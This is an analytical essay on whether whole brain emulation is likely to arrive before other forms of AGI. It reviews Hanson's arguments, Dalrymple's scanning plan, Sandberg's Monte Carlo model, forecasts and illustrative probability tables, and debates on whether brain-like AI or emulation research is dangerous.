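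A commenter on Byrnes's post proposed avoiding most of the biology by filming a mouse from every angle in a room full of sensors, then training an artificial network to make a digital mouse behave the same way. The result would be a simulation of the mouse rather than an emulation. Participants in the dialogue similarly worried that a network trained to predict brain activity might behave quite differently from a person in situations that its training data did not cover.

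The first premise also matters less to the order than it once did. When Hanson wrote in 1994, the lack of a theory of intelligence seemed to hold back AI but not emulation. Developers have since trained language models without such a theory.

### Is broad AI still far off?

Hanson's main argument is about the pace of AI. He thinks that intelligence consists largely of many small abilities, and that AI must therefore improve through many small innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings. He once extrapolated from experts' judgements of past progress and estimated that a typical branch of AI would need two to four centuries to reach human ability. This estimate assumes steady progress, but the experts disagreed about whether progress was steady, speeding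 up or slowing down.

Hanson also has a theory of why brains outperform artificial software, based on two ways of managing complexity. One is modularity, which means building software from parts that depend little on one another, so a programmer can change one without breaking the rest. The other is abstraction, which means replacing many similar pieces with a single general one. He argues in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* that programmers rely mostly on modularity. Computer memory is plentiful, so a programmer with a new task can open an empty file and write a new module.

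Larger brains use more energy and space, and brains do not separate hardware from software, so evolution had to add new abilities by reorganising what was already there. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, this produced a tightly integrated system that is hard to take apart but extremely good at general tasks. Artificial software, by contrast, tends to "rot", or become fragile as programmers adapt it to new conditions, until somebody rewrites it from scratch. Hanson sees little sign of rot in the brain systems that people inherit.

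He infers that artificial software should do best at narrow, self-contained tasks that change quickly, while brains should keep those that depend on many other tasks and require a broad view, such as work near the top of an organisation.

Hanson therefore expects that once emulations were much cheaper than people, they would quickly take back many of the mental tasks that people had recently lost to computers. Computers have been gaining on people partly because computer hardware keeps improving and human brains do not. An emulation would run on the same hardware as any other program, so that advantage would disappear and the quality of the brain's software would matter more.

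The claim allows that computers may do a great deal of human work before the first emulation arrives, so it is mainly about whether emulations would later win that work back. The claim also depends on price, because at the hourly costs estimated earlier, emulations would be far more expensive than senior professionals and would win back very little.

### What Hanson's 80% is an estimate of

In a blog post from the late 2010s, Hanson drew these ideas together and gave a probability of 80%, but this was not his estimate of the chance that emulation comes first.

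Hanson's claim covers the first D doublings of the economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker. He predicts that for some period within that time, more than X% of world income will pay for emulations' work, and that *The Age of Em* will be a useful guide to the world during that period. He did not fix D or X, but he said the book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. His claim could therefore hold even if other kinds of AI had reached AGI decades earlier and were earning most of the other 90%.

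His 80% and the 5% he had given in the book measure different things, so the difference between them is not simply a rise in confidence. The 5% was the minimum share of future situations that he expected his analysis to inform usefully, while the 80% is the probability that a single claim is true.

Hanson recognised that his forecast would be much less likely if a single team could discover a few key insights and quickly build a system that outperformed everyone and everything else at nearly all mental tasks. Because this would require a far bigger jump than any recent innovation in computer science, he thought it so unlikely that only a small minority of researchers should explore it.

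Hanson's other statements about emulation and AI also use different measures. In an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox, he chose computing power. The bet will be settled when AGI of all kinds controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, so an early AGI that ran on few computers would not settle it. Hanson wins if emulation-based AGI controls the larger share of AGI's computing power. He reasoned that a human mind, like a language or a legal code, contains a huge amount of accumulated detail, and that inheriting such a system takes far less work than inventing a substitute.

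Hanson has addressed the order more directly in a bet with Matthew Barnett on whether emulations will come before de novo AGI, which Barnett describes in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. His median date for human-level AI, by either route, was about 2150. His guess does not imply that emulation is more likely to come first than all kinds of AI combined. To use invented numbers, someone could agree with Hanson while giving emulation 35%, language models 30% and other kinds of AI 35%.

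According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Hanson believed as of 2024 that emulations would arrive before other forms of cheap AGI. This claim is limited to cheap AGI, so an AGI that cost more than the workers it could replace might come earlier without contradicting him. In the Foresight Institute talk *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023), he suggested that the age of emulations could begin in the next century, and he returned to the subject in the institute's *The Age of EM* (2026). However, describing an emulation society does not commit him to the view that it will precede AGI.

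### Could enough money bring emulation soon?

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, worked on recording the worm's nervous system before turning to AI safety. In 2023 he presented what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding".

The plan, which Foresight Institute summarises, relies on expansion microscopy, with fluorescent labels on the receptors at synapses and many microscopes working in parallel. To learn how to turn these still images into a running model, researchers would practise on organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a laboratory. They would record a living organoid's activity, scan the organoid, and train AI to predict the activity from the scan.

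In the dialogue, Dalrymple worked out what the microscopes would cost. A human brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expanding the tissue 11 times in each direction would increase its volume to about 1.9 cubic metres, and one microscope covers about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. The scan would therefore take

1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.

Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, or $120 billion at $200,000 each. The dialogue gives about $500 billion and 15 years for the whole project. Mass production might make the microscopes much cheaper. If the price fell by 20% each time production doubled, the last microscopes would cost about 1.4% as much as the first.

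Dalrymple also considered a much cheaper scan using X-rays from particle accelerators, for which the equipment would cost about $3 billion. X-rays can distinguish very few molecular labels, so this would work only if researchers could infer a synapse's receptors from its shape and size. They would have to label many samples to find out whether that was possible.

Dalrymple's main technical worry was the labels. A common argument holds that because thought is fast, the relevant processes must be electrical and so must happen at cell membranes and synapses. Dalrymple accepted much of this argument but added that membranes contain dozens of proteins that differ in important ways, and that a scan would have to measure how much of each is present. Technicians might do this by labelling the tissue in repeated rounds or by making tags that combine several colours. He put the chance that these proteins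 would be a blocker at about 70%. He put the chance at about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which Lisa Thiergart of MIRI had pointed out can affect how synapses change.

Another participant worried more about the research process. When a simulation disagreed with the living tissue, the fault could lie in the software, the scan, the recording or some process that nobody had considered. With enough adjustable parameters, a bad model might keep fitting the data well, and the researchers might never discover what they had missed. One commenter wanted a proof of concept in the worm before anyone moved on to larger brains. Dalrymple's list of first steps for a $1 billion budget included finishing the work on the worm and running experiments with labels and organoids.

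A more basic limitation of the plan, which Dalrymple described in the comments, is that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Participants disagreed about how much such an emulation could do. One suggested that a copy of a mathematics olympiad medallist, scanned on the way into the exam, might still solve the problems. Another replied that the medallist had become good at such problems over months of practice, and that a copy unable to master anything new would add little to what AI could already do.

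Dalrymple thought frozen copies might be enough if people could divide hard problems into small pieces, each solvable by a thinker with no memory of the rest, but he was very unsure that this was possible. Frozen copies might not count as AGI, so his 2040 target is only weak evidence that a complete emulation could arrive by then. He has since stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he does not think it would "save the world" even if it worked.

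The plan has also become less appealing with time, since a 15-year project begun in late 2026 would finish in 2041. AI could shorten the schedule, but participants in the dialogue expected it to help first with image analysis and last with manufacturing and maintaining the microscopes, which might require something close to superintelligence. If so, AI would remove the last bottlenecks too late for emulation to come first.

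### What general-purpose AI does to the argument

Hanson expected broad machine ability to emerge slowly, as the economy accumulated many specialised tools. The general-purpose systems of 2025 and 2026 do not fit that expectation well. One trained model can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts, and a better training method often improves many such abilities at once. Hanson's doubts about a lone inventor have held up better, since several companies have built systems of similar ability. But broad AI could still arrive soon without a lone inventor, and the case for emulation first fails if it does.

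Hanson's contrast between brains and artificial software has also weakened. He was mostly describing code that people write by hand, and he mentioned only in passing that a few parts of it come from statistical analysis of large datasets. Language models are software of that statistical kind, and like the brain as he describes it, they are learned and tangled, so nobody can easily divide them into independent modules. Developers replace old models with newly trained ones, which is a little like software rot, but the new models have still become more general.

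Language models also weaken the reasoning behind Hanson's bet with Fox. Hanson expected the winning minds to inherit the accumulated detail of human thought instead of reinventing it. A language model gets much of that detail from human writing, without anyone scanning a brain.

Hanson could reply that benchmark scores don't show whether AI can replace workers. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed why chess and routine benchmarks poorly predict how AI will perform in the economy. He prefers to look at pay: human workers earn far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. His own experience also makes him distrust demonstrations. Impressive ones persuaded him in 1983 to leave physics for nine years of AI research, and he says similar ones have appeared every decade since 1950.

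The reply has some merit, because a system may pass every exam in a profession and still be unable to do the job, and economists' evidence on AI's effects so far is mixed. But whether a system is AGI depends on what it can do, and pay lags behind capability because firms take time to adopt even a capable system.

Forecasts based on AI's share of pay also depend heavily on how the trend is extended. Ege Erdil remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI has automated so little of the economy that extrapolating its share, as Hanson likes to do, suggests a timeline of centuries. As a made-up example, if AI's share of all pay rose from 0.05% to 0.1% in a year, reaching 50% would take almost 1,000 more years if the share kept rising by 0.05 percentage points a year, but only about nine if it kept doubling every year.

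AI revenue has already grown faster than Hanson expected. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and in autumn 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning. A billion dollars is tiny compared with the world's wages, so the bet is weak evidence of how many workers AI has replaced. But emulation does worse on the same measure, because emulations earn nothing. Even if AI's small share of pay showed that AGI was distant, it would not show that emulation was any closer.

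The case for emulation first now relies mainly on AI progress stalling. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) takes up AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI will come either this decade or much later. If it doesn't come this decade, emulation will have more time to catch up, which is a reason to keep working on it as a hedge. But a stall would probably slow emulation too, since researchers depend on AI to trace neurons and hope to use it to fit their models.

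## How likely is emulation to come first?

Most people who have forecast the order directly give emulation at most a few percent chance of coming first. Separate forecasts of the two arrival dates make the order less certain, because some put AGI in the 2040s and at least one puts emulation in that decade too. Combining these dates sensibly requires knowing what milestone each one refers to.

### When might emulation arrive?

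The most widely quoted date for whole brain emulation is 2064. It comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014), a Future of Humanity Institute working paper, though some later papers credit it to the 2008 roadmap. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws its uncertain inputs at random and calculates the result, and Sandberg ran his 100,000 times.

In each run, emulation needs enough computing power, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these does:

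T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The date when hardware is ready depends on three random draws. The first is the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, which determines the computing load. The second is a budget, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale between $1 million and $1 billion. The third is a future path for the price of computing, which Sandberg drew by fitting an S-shaped curve to historical data. Hardware is ready once the budget buys enough computing to run one emulation at normal human speed.

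For the other two dates, Sandberg assumed that serious work on brain-scale scanning would begin within the next 30 years. Scanning would then take ten years, give or take ten. The time needed for the neuroscience would vary far more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

A quarter of the successful runs finish before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% finish before 2040. In 20% of all runs, computers never become good enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40%. This estimate depends on the neuroscience problem having a solution, and Sandberg did not try to estimate how likely that is.

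The result is sensitive to the computing forecast. An earlier version used a different dataset and gave a median of 2059, but more than half of its runs never succeeded. Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the S-shaped curve makes the price of computing reach a permanent floor. He found it very implausible that artificial computers would never become cheap enough to do what brains already do. But in a variant of Sandberg's later version, removing the floor delays the median to 2115, because a simple exponential curve follows the slow long-run trend in prices and misses the faster progress after 2000.

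Hardware arrived last in 56% of Sandberg's main runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But at current prices, renting the 40,000-chip machine described earlier would cost about $700 million a year, which is within Sandberg's budget limit. If that design is detailed enough, computing is nearly ready and the date depends on scanning and neuroscience. Those parts of the model have the least evidence behind them, and Sandberg called his inputs "the author's own guesses".

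In a more recent estimate, Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, with each step depending on the one before. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it as late as the 2090s. The mouse date already looks hard to meet. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033.

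Schons's date is for a model of a generic human brain, which would be an AGI if it could learn. Copying a particular person's brain would probably take longer.

In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019) gave a median date of November 2073. Their forecasts ranged from January 2042 to 2207, so they disagreed widely about the date but agreed that emulation is unlikely in the next 15 years.

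### When might AGI arrive?

AGI forecasts vary even more with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for the research organisation RAND. AI models largely drafted the report, and researchers checked it. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

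Both dates were earlier than in a survey from the previous year, by 13 and 48 years respectively. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now centre on the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

In March 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. It was much the same in late July. To count, a system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), show robotic skills and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming. The robotics requirement could delay the date even if AI could already do most desk work. But a system might also meet every criterion and still be unable to replace a human worker.

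The survey's 2047 date is for AI that outperforms humans at every task. An emulated lawyer would count as a human-level digital mind without doing that, so an emulation date shouldn't be compared directly with 2047. AI's date would be earlier if it only had to meet the same standard as emulation.

The survey also predates the general-purpose systems of 2025 and 2026, although people still supervise most of those systems' longer projects. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering the slower forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

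### Forecasts of the order itself

Metaculus has a long-running question on the order, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*. Emulation wins if a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human arrives before any other digital system that matches most or all core human cognitive abilities. Brain-like AI would therefore count against emulation. In mid-October 2025, Metaculus showed a 1% chance of emulation coming first, based on 434 forecasters. A similar Metaculus question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, also stood at 1% that month and had fallen to 0.5% by 26 July 2026.

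The 1% applies only if one of the technologies arrives before 2060, because otherwise the question resolves as ambiguous and no forecast counts. It therefore leaves out the futures in which AI takes a very long time to develop, where emulation would have its best chance of coming first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance of at least one arriving before 2060, and that emulation comes first in 1% of those cases. If it also came first in 40% of the remaining cases, its overall chance would be nearly 5%.

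Daniel Eth gave emulation about a 3% chance of preceding any other AGI, in a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053*, a small prediction market on the site Manifold. He put the chance of its coming first and arriving by 2053 at about 1%, so most of the 3% is for arrival after 2053. Eth says he used to be much more optimistic about emulation coming first.

In an older survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Answers differed sharply between groups. KatjaGrace reports that 46% of participants from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) included emulation among their choices, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors did. Respondents could choose several approaches, and an approach can contribute to AGI without getting there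 first, so these answers are not forecasts of whether emulation or AI will come first.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a more recent survey, is even easier to mistake for a forecast of whether emulation or AI will come first. It asked 67 experts which kind of digital mind would exist first. The median probabilities were 50% for a machine-learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for some other system and 20% for no digital mind ever. If the 20% is left out, these figures might seem to imply that emulation has about a one-in-five chance of coming first, far above the Metaculus figure.

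But the survey defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. Such a system might not be intelligent enough to count as AGI, and an AGI need not be conscious. A forecaster could be certain that a language model will become AGI in 2032 and that an emulation will follow in 2070. If she also thinks there is a 30% chance that language models cannot be conscious, and is sure that emulations can, she should give emulation a 30% chance of being the first digital mind but no chance of being the first AGI.

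The respondents' other answers suggest that many reasoned this way. They gave a median probability of 88% that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. The brain-simulation category also included emulations of animals, which might qualify as digital minds without being able to do human intellectual work.

On another survey question, more relevant to the order, 89% of the experts thought a digital mind was unlikely to arrive before AGI. As Caviola and Saad point out, they may simply have been confident that AGI is near. The sample also probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are plausible or important. Several respondents expected AI to help create emulations, which again implies that AI would come first.

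### Combining the dates

Separate forecasts of when emulation and AI will arrive can be combined to estimate how likely each is to come first. The numbers below are illustrative. Each column divides 100% probability among four periods, and "AI" means any AGI that is not an emulation, including brain-like AI.

| Period | Emulation | AI, medium | AI, fast | AI, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2035 | 1% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
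| 2035–50 | 9% | 25% | 12% | 32% |
| 2050–75 | 40% | 15% | 5% | 23% |
| Later or never | 50% | 10% | 3% | 25% |

The estimates in the emulation column are a little more conservative than Sandberg's main result. The median in the slow AI column is in the late 2040s, as in the survey of AI researchers.

Assume for now that the two dates are independent, so that learning one would tell you nothing about the other. Emulation comes first if it arrives in an earlier period than AI. If both arrive in the same dated period, give each a half chance of having been first. With the medium AI forecast, the calculation is:

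- Emulation by 2035: 1% × (half of 50% + 50%) = 0.75%
- Emulation in 2035–50: 9% × (half of 25% + 25%) ≈ 3.4%
- Emulation in 2050–75: 40% × (half of 15% + 10%) = 7%

The total chance that emulation comes first is about 11%. There is also a 5% chance that emulation and AI both fall in the last period (50% × 10%). This includes futures in which neither ever arrives, so we can't split the 5% evenly between the two orders. If emulation came first in all of these cases, its chance would rise to about 16%.

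| AI forecast | Emulation first, by 2075 | If emulation also wins every case in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4% | 6% |
| Medium | 11% | 16% |
| Slow | 21% | 34% |

Under the medium AI forecast, emulation has an 11% chance of coming first, and 7 of those 11 percentage points come from emulation arriving between 2050 and 2075. When emulation comes first, it is usually because AI is late, not because emulation is early. Doubling the chance of emulation before 2050, from 10% to 20%, would raise the 11% only to about 15%, whereas switching to the slow AI forecast would almost double it. The AI forecast therefore matters most for estimating the order.

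Splitting ties evenly probably overstates the chance that emulation comes first. If both arrived by 2035, AI could have come at any time in the period, whereas emulation would almost certainly have come near the end. If every tie counted as AI coming first, the medium figure would fall from 11% to about 7%.

### When AI helps to build emulations

The arrival dates of AI and emulation are not really independent, because AI can speed up work on emulation. This makes early emulation more likely, but it does not necessarily make emulation more likely to come first. For example, if an AGI arrives in 2033 and builds an emulation in 2036, emulation has arrived early but still after AGI.

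The emulation column should therefore contain only the chance that emulation arrives without an AGI's help. A forecast such as Metaculus's 2073 probably covers arrival with or without that help. Suppose that half of the chance in each dated period depends on AGI already existing. Removing that half leaves 0.5%, 4.5% and 20% in those periods, and 75% in the last one. With the medium AI forecast, emulation's chance of coming first by 2075 then falls from 11% to under 6%. Counting every late case in emulation's favour would raise it to about 13%.

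AI short of AGI could help emulation come first, but only if it could remove the main obstacles to emulation while still being unable to do most other intellectual work.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation would take at least about a year to arrive after AGI. The author assumes help from superintelligent AI, which would design much better experiments. But the remaining work is physical, and much of it has to happen in sequence.

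The AI would first need to learn the rules by which neurons change. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature enough for experiments. The AI might avoid some of this wait by simulating synapses in molecular detail, but with current algorithms each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. The AI would then have to test the whole process on mouse brains. Even if each round of testing and improvement took only two months, this stage would last at least several months.

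Scanning a human brain would make sense only after that. Technicians or robots would divide the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre, and each block would spend four or five days in processing. More equipment would allow more blocks to be processed at once but would not speed up the chemistry, so preparation would still take several weeks. More microscopes would speed up imaging, but finishing in a month instead of a year would take about 190,000 of them instead of 16,000. The world currently makes only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year.

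The memo puts the minimum at roughly six months, assuming that molecular simulation largely works, every stage succeeds at the first attempt and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. Its author thinks more than 12 months is more realistic, and longer still if a careful team wanted to test the method on monkeys. By the memo's rough estimate, all the work done before AGI would shorten the wait by only half a month if AGI were three years away and three months if it were 20 years away, because the AI would redo most of the intellectual work.

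A year is better read as a lower limit than as a central estimate. An AGI only as capable as good human researchers would take longer than a superintelligent one. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process dramatically, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps and requires skills that people learn through years of laboratory work. Forecasters are even more doubtful. In November 2025, they gave a 1% chance on the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened*, posted by will_aldred (2024).

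This disagreement may arise partly because the memo is about how fast emulation could follow if somebody made it a priority, whereas the Metaculus forecasters also had to consider whether anybody would. Once cheaper AI could do the same work, there would be less commercial reason to spend billions on copying a brain.

### If AI development stopped for a long time

A long halt to AI development could reverse the order. Suppose there is a 10% chance, not already included in the fast AI forecast, that governments stop work on AGI until 2075 while brain research continues. If emulation then had an even chance of arriving by 2075, its overall chance of coming first would be

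0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 9%,

about twice the figure without a halt. If its chance during the halt were only 20%, the total would be about 6%.

Nobody knows which of those numbers is closer to the truth. The Manifold market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053* gave emulation a 38% chance, but with very little trading. Eth's figures imply a chance of roughly 2.5% under the same condition. He put the chance of AGI by 2053 at about 60%, and the chance that emulation arrives first by then is only about 1%. Dividing that 1% by the remaining 40% chance of no AGI gives 2.5%.

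If AI had not been developed, the likelihood of emulation would depend partly on why. A technical stall in AI would probably slow emulation too. If governments had banned AGI, money and researchers might move into brain science instead, unless the ban also covered research that could lead to brain-like AI.

A halt that began today would have to last more than 20 years for emulation to arrive first, even on Schons's optimistic dates. A halt that began just before AGI might not need to last as long if laboratories could still use the most capable AI already built. Developing emulation would probably still take them longer than the memo's estimate of one year, because that estimate relies on AI more capable than the halt would allow.

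## Would brain research produce brain-like AI before a full emulation?

If brain research leads to AGI at all, brain-like AI will probably come before a complete emulation. A team trying to copy a brain has to learn how brains work, and AI developers could use much of that knowledge long before the team finished its copy. It is less clear how much this matters, because AI has advanced quickly with little help from neuroscience.

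### How the same research serves both routes

Whole brain emulation and brain-like AI are linked because, as Salamon noted, both use brain imaging, hardware, and computational neuroscience, which turns brain images into models a computer can run.

Brain research could help AI developers before it makes a full emulation possible. A map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex would be less than a millionth of what an emulation team needs, but an AI developer might already spot a wiring pattern in it that repeats across the cortex and try it out in an artificial network. Similarly, if a laboratory worked out how one kind of synapse strengthens with experience, a developer could test that rule straight away and use ordinary machine learning for everything else, while an emulation team would still need equally accurate rules for every other kind. The emulation would also need tens of thousands of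 chips to hold the state of every synapse, whereas a network that borrowed only the principles might need far fewer.

A developer of brain-like AI can stop earlier at every stage than one building an emulation, because the AI doesn't have to contain anyone's memories, or even model the brain accurately, as long as it works. Emulation could still come first if engineers copied a brain without understanding it, but that looks difficult, as the oxytocin research showed.

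Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, considers a case more favorable to emulation, in which a complete human connectome is already available when researchers work out how the brain learns. Emulation and brain-like AI might then arrive at nearly the same time, and with secrecy and luck an emulation project might have a few years without competition. But Byrnes gives reasons why emulation could take years longer. Brain algorithms may run best on chips in a form quite unlike neurons, so engineers would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. The connectome might lack essential data, such as which genes are active in each cell. And an adult brain has spent decades learning to control one body, which the emulation would no longer have.

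Coupling also makes it hard to choose what to fund. Salamon thought hardware progress would be hard to speed up and that engineers could automate imaging, which left computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck. But computational neuroscience would also uncover the brain's learning rules, so funding the most obvious way to speed up emulation would probably also help brain-like AI the most. Funding only scanning would carry less risk, but researchers also need a model to turn a scan into a running emulation.

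Flight is a natural comparison, because engineers borrowed principles from birds but never built a copy of one. Otto Lilienthal studied the wings of storks before he built his gliders, and the Wright brothers noticed that buzzards twist their wing tips to keep their balance.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Nobody had much reason to copy a particular bird, so there was no serious copying project for the aeroplane to beat. Early aviators could also watch wings from the outside and test new shapes cheaply, whereas most of what a brain does is hidden. If Hanson is right that intelligence consists of many small abilities, a few borrowed principles may not achieve much. Aeroplanes also needed petrol engines, which were not based on birds, so their history supports de novo AI about as well as brain-like AI. Other technologies developed in the opposite order. For example, drug companies were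 growing penicillin from mould in the 1940s, more than a decade before chemists learned to synthesise it from scratch.

### Why Bostrom ranked brain-like AI as the least safe

Bostrom predicted in 2014 that emulation research would probably lead to brain-like AI before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He considered this a bad outcome because he thought brain-like AI was more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Eth reasons that engineers who designed an AI from scratch might give it a clean structure, which would make it easier to align with whatever values they chose. A brain-like AI would be messier and would not inherit a person's compassion. An emulation might be messier still, but it would have the compassion and other values of the person scanned.

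Bostrom suggested that promoting de novo AI might be better even if emulation were safer, because a push for emulation could produce brain-like AI instead.

Eth accepts the ranking and plots it as a J-shaped curve, with similarity to the human brain on the horizontal axis and expected safety on the vertical axis. Expected safety falls as AI becomes somewhat brain-like, then rises above its starting level as AI becomes nearly human.

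The left-hand side of the curve looks less convincing now than it did in 2014 or 2017. Language models are de novo AI, but their internal workings are also tangled, and nobody can inspect one and find a clear list of its goals. They also have no inborn compassion. Bostrom's reasons still favour a faithful emulation over brain-like AI, but they no longer clearly favour de novo AI over it.

The curve also treats similarity to the brain as a single quantity. An AI with the brain's social instincts but an artificial way of learning could be much safer than one with the brain's learning rules but none of its social instincts, even if the two were equally similar to a brain overall.

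### Eth's case for nanoscale probes

Eth disagrees with Bostrom about what to do. He thinks emulation is worth promoting, mainly because emulations could help people build later AI safely. But he thinks so only if the effort doesn't make brain-like AI more likely to come first, so he looked for technologies that would help emulation more than brain-like AI.

General neuroscience doesn't favor emulation over brain-like AI, since both depend on it. More powerful hardware helps emulation somewhat more, because an emulation has to simulate so much detail. But Eth worried that abundant hardware would let the first AGI run in huge numbers, or let developers produce one by brute force without understanding it.

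Eth's preferred candidate was the nanoscale neural probe, which does not yet exist. In a forum discussion of the paper, he described these probes as nanoparticles or tiny robots that would scan a living brain from the inside. He imagined them monitoring every neuron in a large circuit at once for many different chemical signals.

Eth thought emulation would probably be impossible without the probes, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside and between cells in ways a wiring diagram doesn't show. Neurons use about ten common neurotransmitters and roughly 200 less common signalling chemicals, and they also affect each other through local electric fields. Microscopy that destroys the tissue shows its structure but not its activity, and electrodes can follow only a few cells at a time. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed combining destructive scans with experiments on neurons in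 dishes, but Eth doubted that this would yield enough detail, since cells often behave differently outside the body. Developers of brain-like AI could manage without the probes, because if they didn't know what some chemical did, they could invent a substitute.

The probes would still help brain-like AI somewhat, which might let it overtake de novo AI. Eth answers that emulation and brain-like AI are probably close together in time, because they share so many inputs, while de novo AI is further away from both. To use invented dates, suppose de novo AI is due in 2045, brain-like AI in 2060 and emulation in 2062. If the probes brought brain-like AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation would arrive in 2056 and overtake brain-like AI, which would arrive in 2057, still 12 years after de novo AI. Real dates are uncertain, so the probes would shift probabilities, but by the same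 logic they could make brain-like AI less likely to come first.

One commenter objected that biologists rarely need nanotechnology to study very small things, and that they can do much of this research with existing tools such as fluorescence microscopy. Another suggested avoiding the scanning problem with an artificial extension to the brain, which would gradually take over as the biological parts aged. Eth replied that engineers would need to understand the brain in great detail to build such an extension. Otherwise, the result might be intelligent but behave so differently from the original person that "brain-like AI" would be a better name for it.

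*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, questions whether anyone could read out a whole living brain in fine detail, because no known channel could carry that much data out of the tissue without damaging it. This is less of a problem if researchers only want to sample some circuits and learn their rules.

But sampling circuits could also make Eth's plan backfire. One of the main obstacles to finding the brain's learning rules is that methods that can show a synapse's molecular state also destroy the synapse. Probes that solved this problem would give developers of brain-like AI the information they most want. The argument from the closer race also requires emulation to be only slightly behind brain-like AI, but Byrnes's reasons for expecting a lag of years suggest it may be much further behind.

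### Is emulation research harmful by default?

The LessWrong post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the worry further, arguing that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems in emulating a brain would do harm, because AI developers would use the partial results to build more capable systems. On this view, a finished emulation would be extremely valuable, because an emulated person might become intelligent enough to protect humanity from dangerous AI. But a research programme is much more likely to end up within the 5% to 95% range than to finish.

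Under a very broad definition, partial brain emulation is anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, which could include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. Partial results are almost bound to come first because some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, measure or model than others. Brain research also produces data gradually, not all at once near the end of a project. And anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain would already have been able to copy a piece of cortex.

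Machine learning makes the problem worse. A team that can't measure how neurons change over several hours might train artificial learning rules as a substitute until the whole model performs well. Many different rules could achieve this, and only a few would match those in humans. The finished model might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, then drift as its artificial rules took effect. The training would make the model more capable but leave less reason to trust it, since the case for trusting an emulation is that it is basically a person.

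The author considers several ways an emulation project could avoid producing fragments useful to AI developers. It could keep its results secret, but it would have to do many years of difficult science without leaks. It could try to copy everything and understand nothing, which might work with a machine that recorded every atom in a brain, but any realistic project would need models and small tests. Or it could leave out long-term learning. The author thinks this would keep the most dangerous algorithms out of AI developers' hands, but that an emulated person who lasted only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

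The post allows for exceptions. A frozen emulation might be both easy to make and useful, or partial emulations might be harder to exploit than the author expects. Mapping connections without trying to work out the brain's learning algorithm might do more good than harm. Emulation would also add little danger if another group had already discovered the important brain algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a powerful AI. In that case, it could make sense to race to finish an emulation. The author names Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, as a group that might make such a discovery. One of its neuroscientists has spoken of finding the brain's "core algorithm".

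The argument is strongest for a project close to success. Such a project must have put most of the brain's abilities into software, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without creating something useful on the way. The argument applies less to research at its present stage. Current fly models cannot learn, so they offer little to an AI developer. The author concedes that AI seems to have gained little from brain research so far, and attributes this to how little of the brain anyone has emulated.

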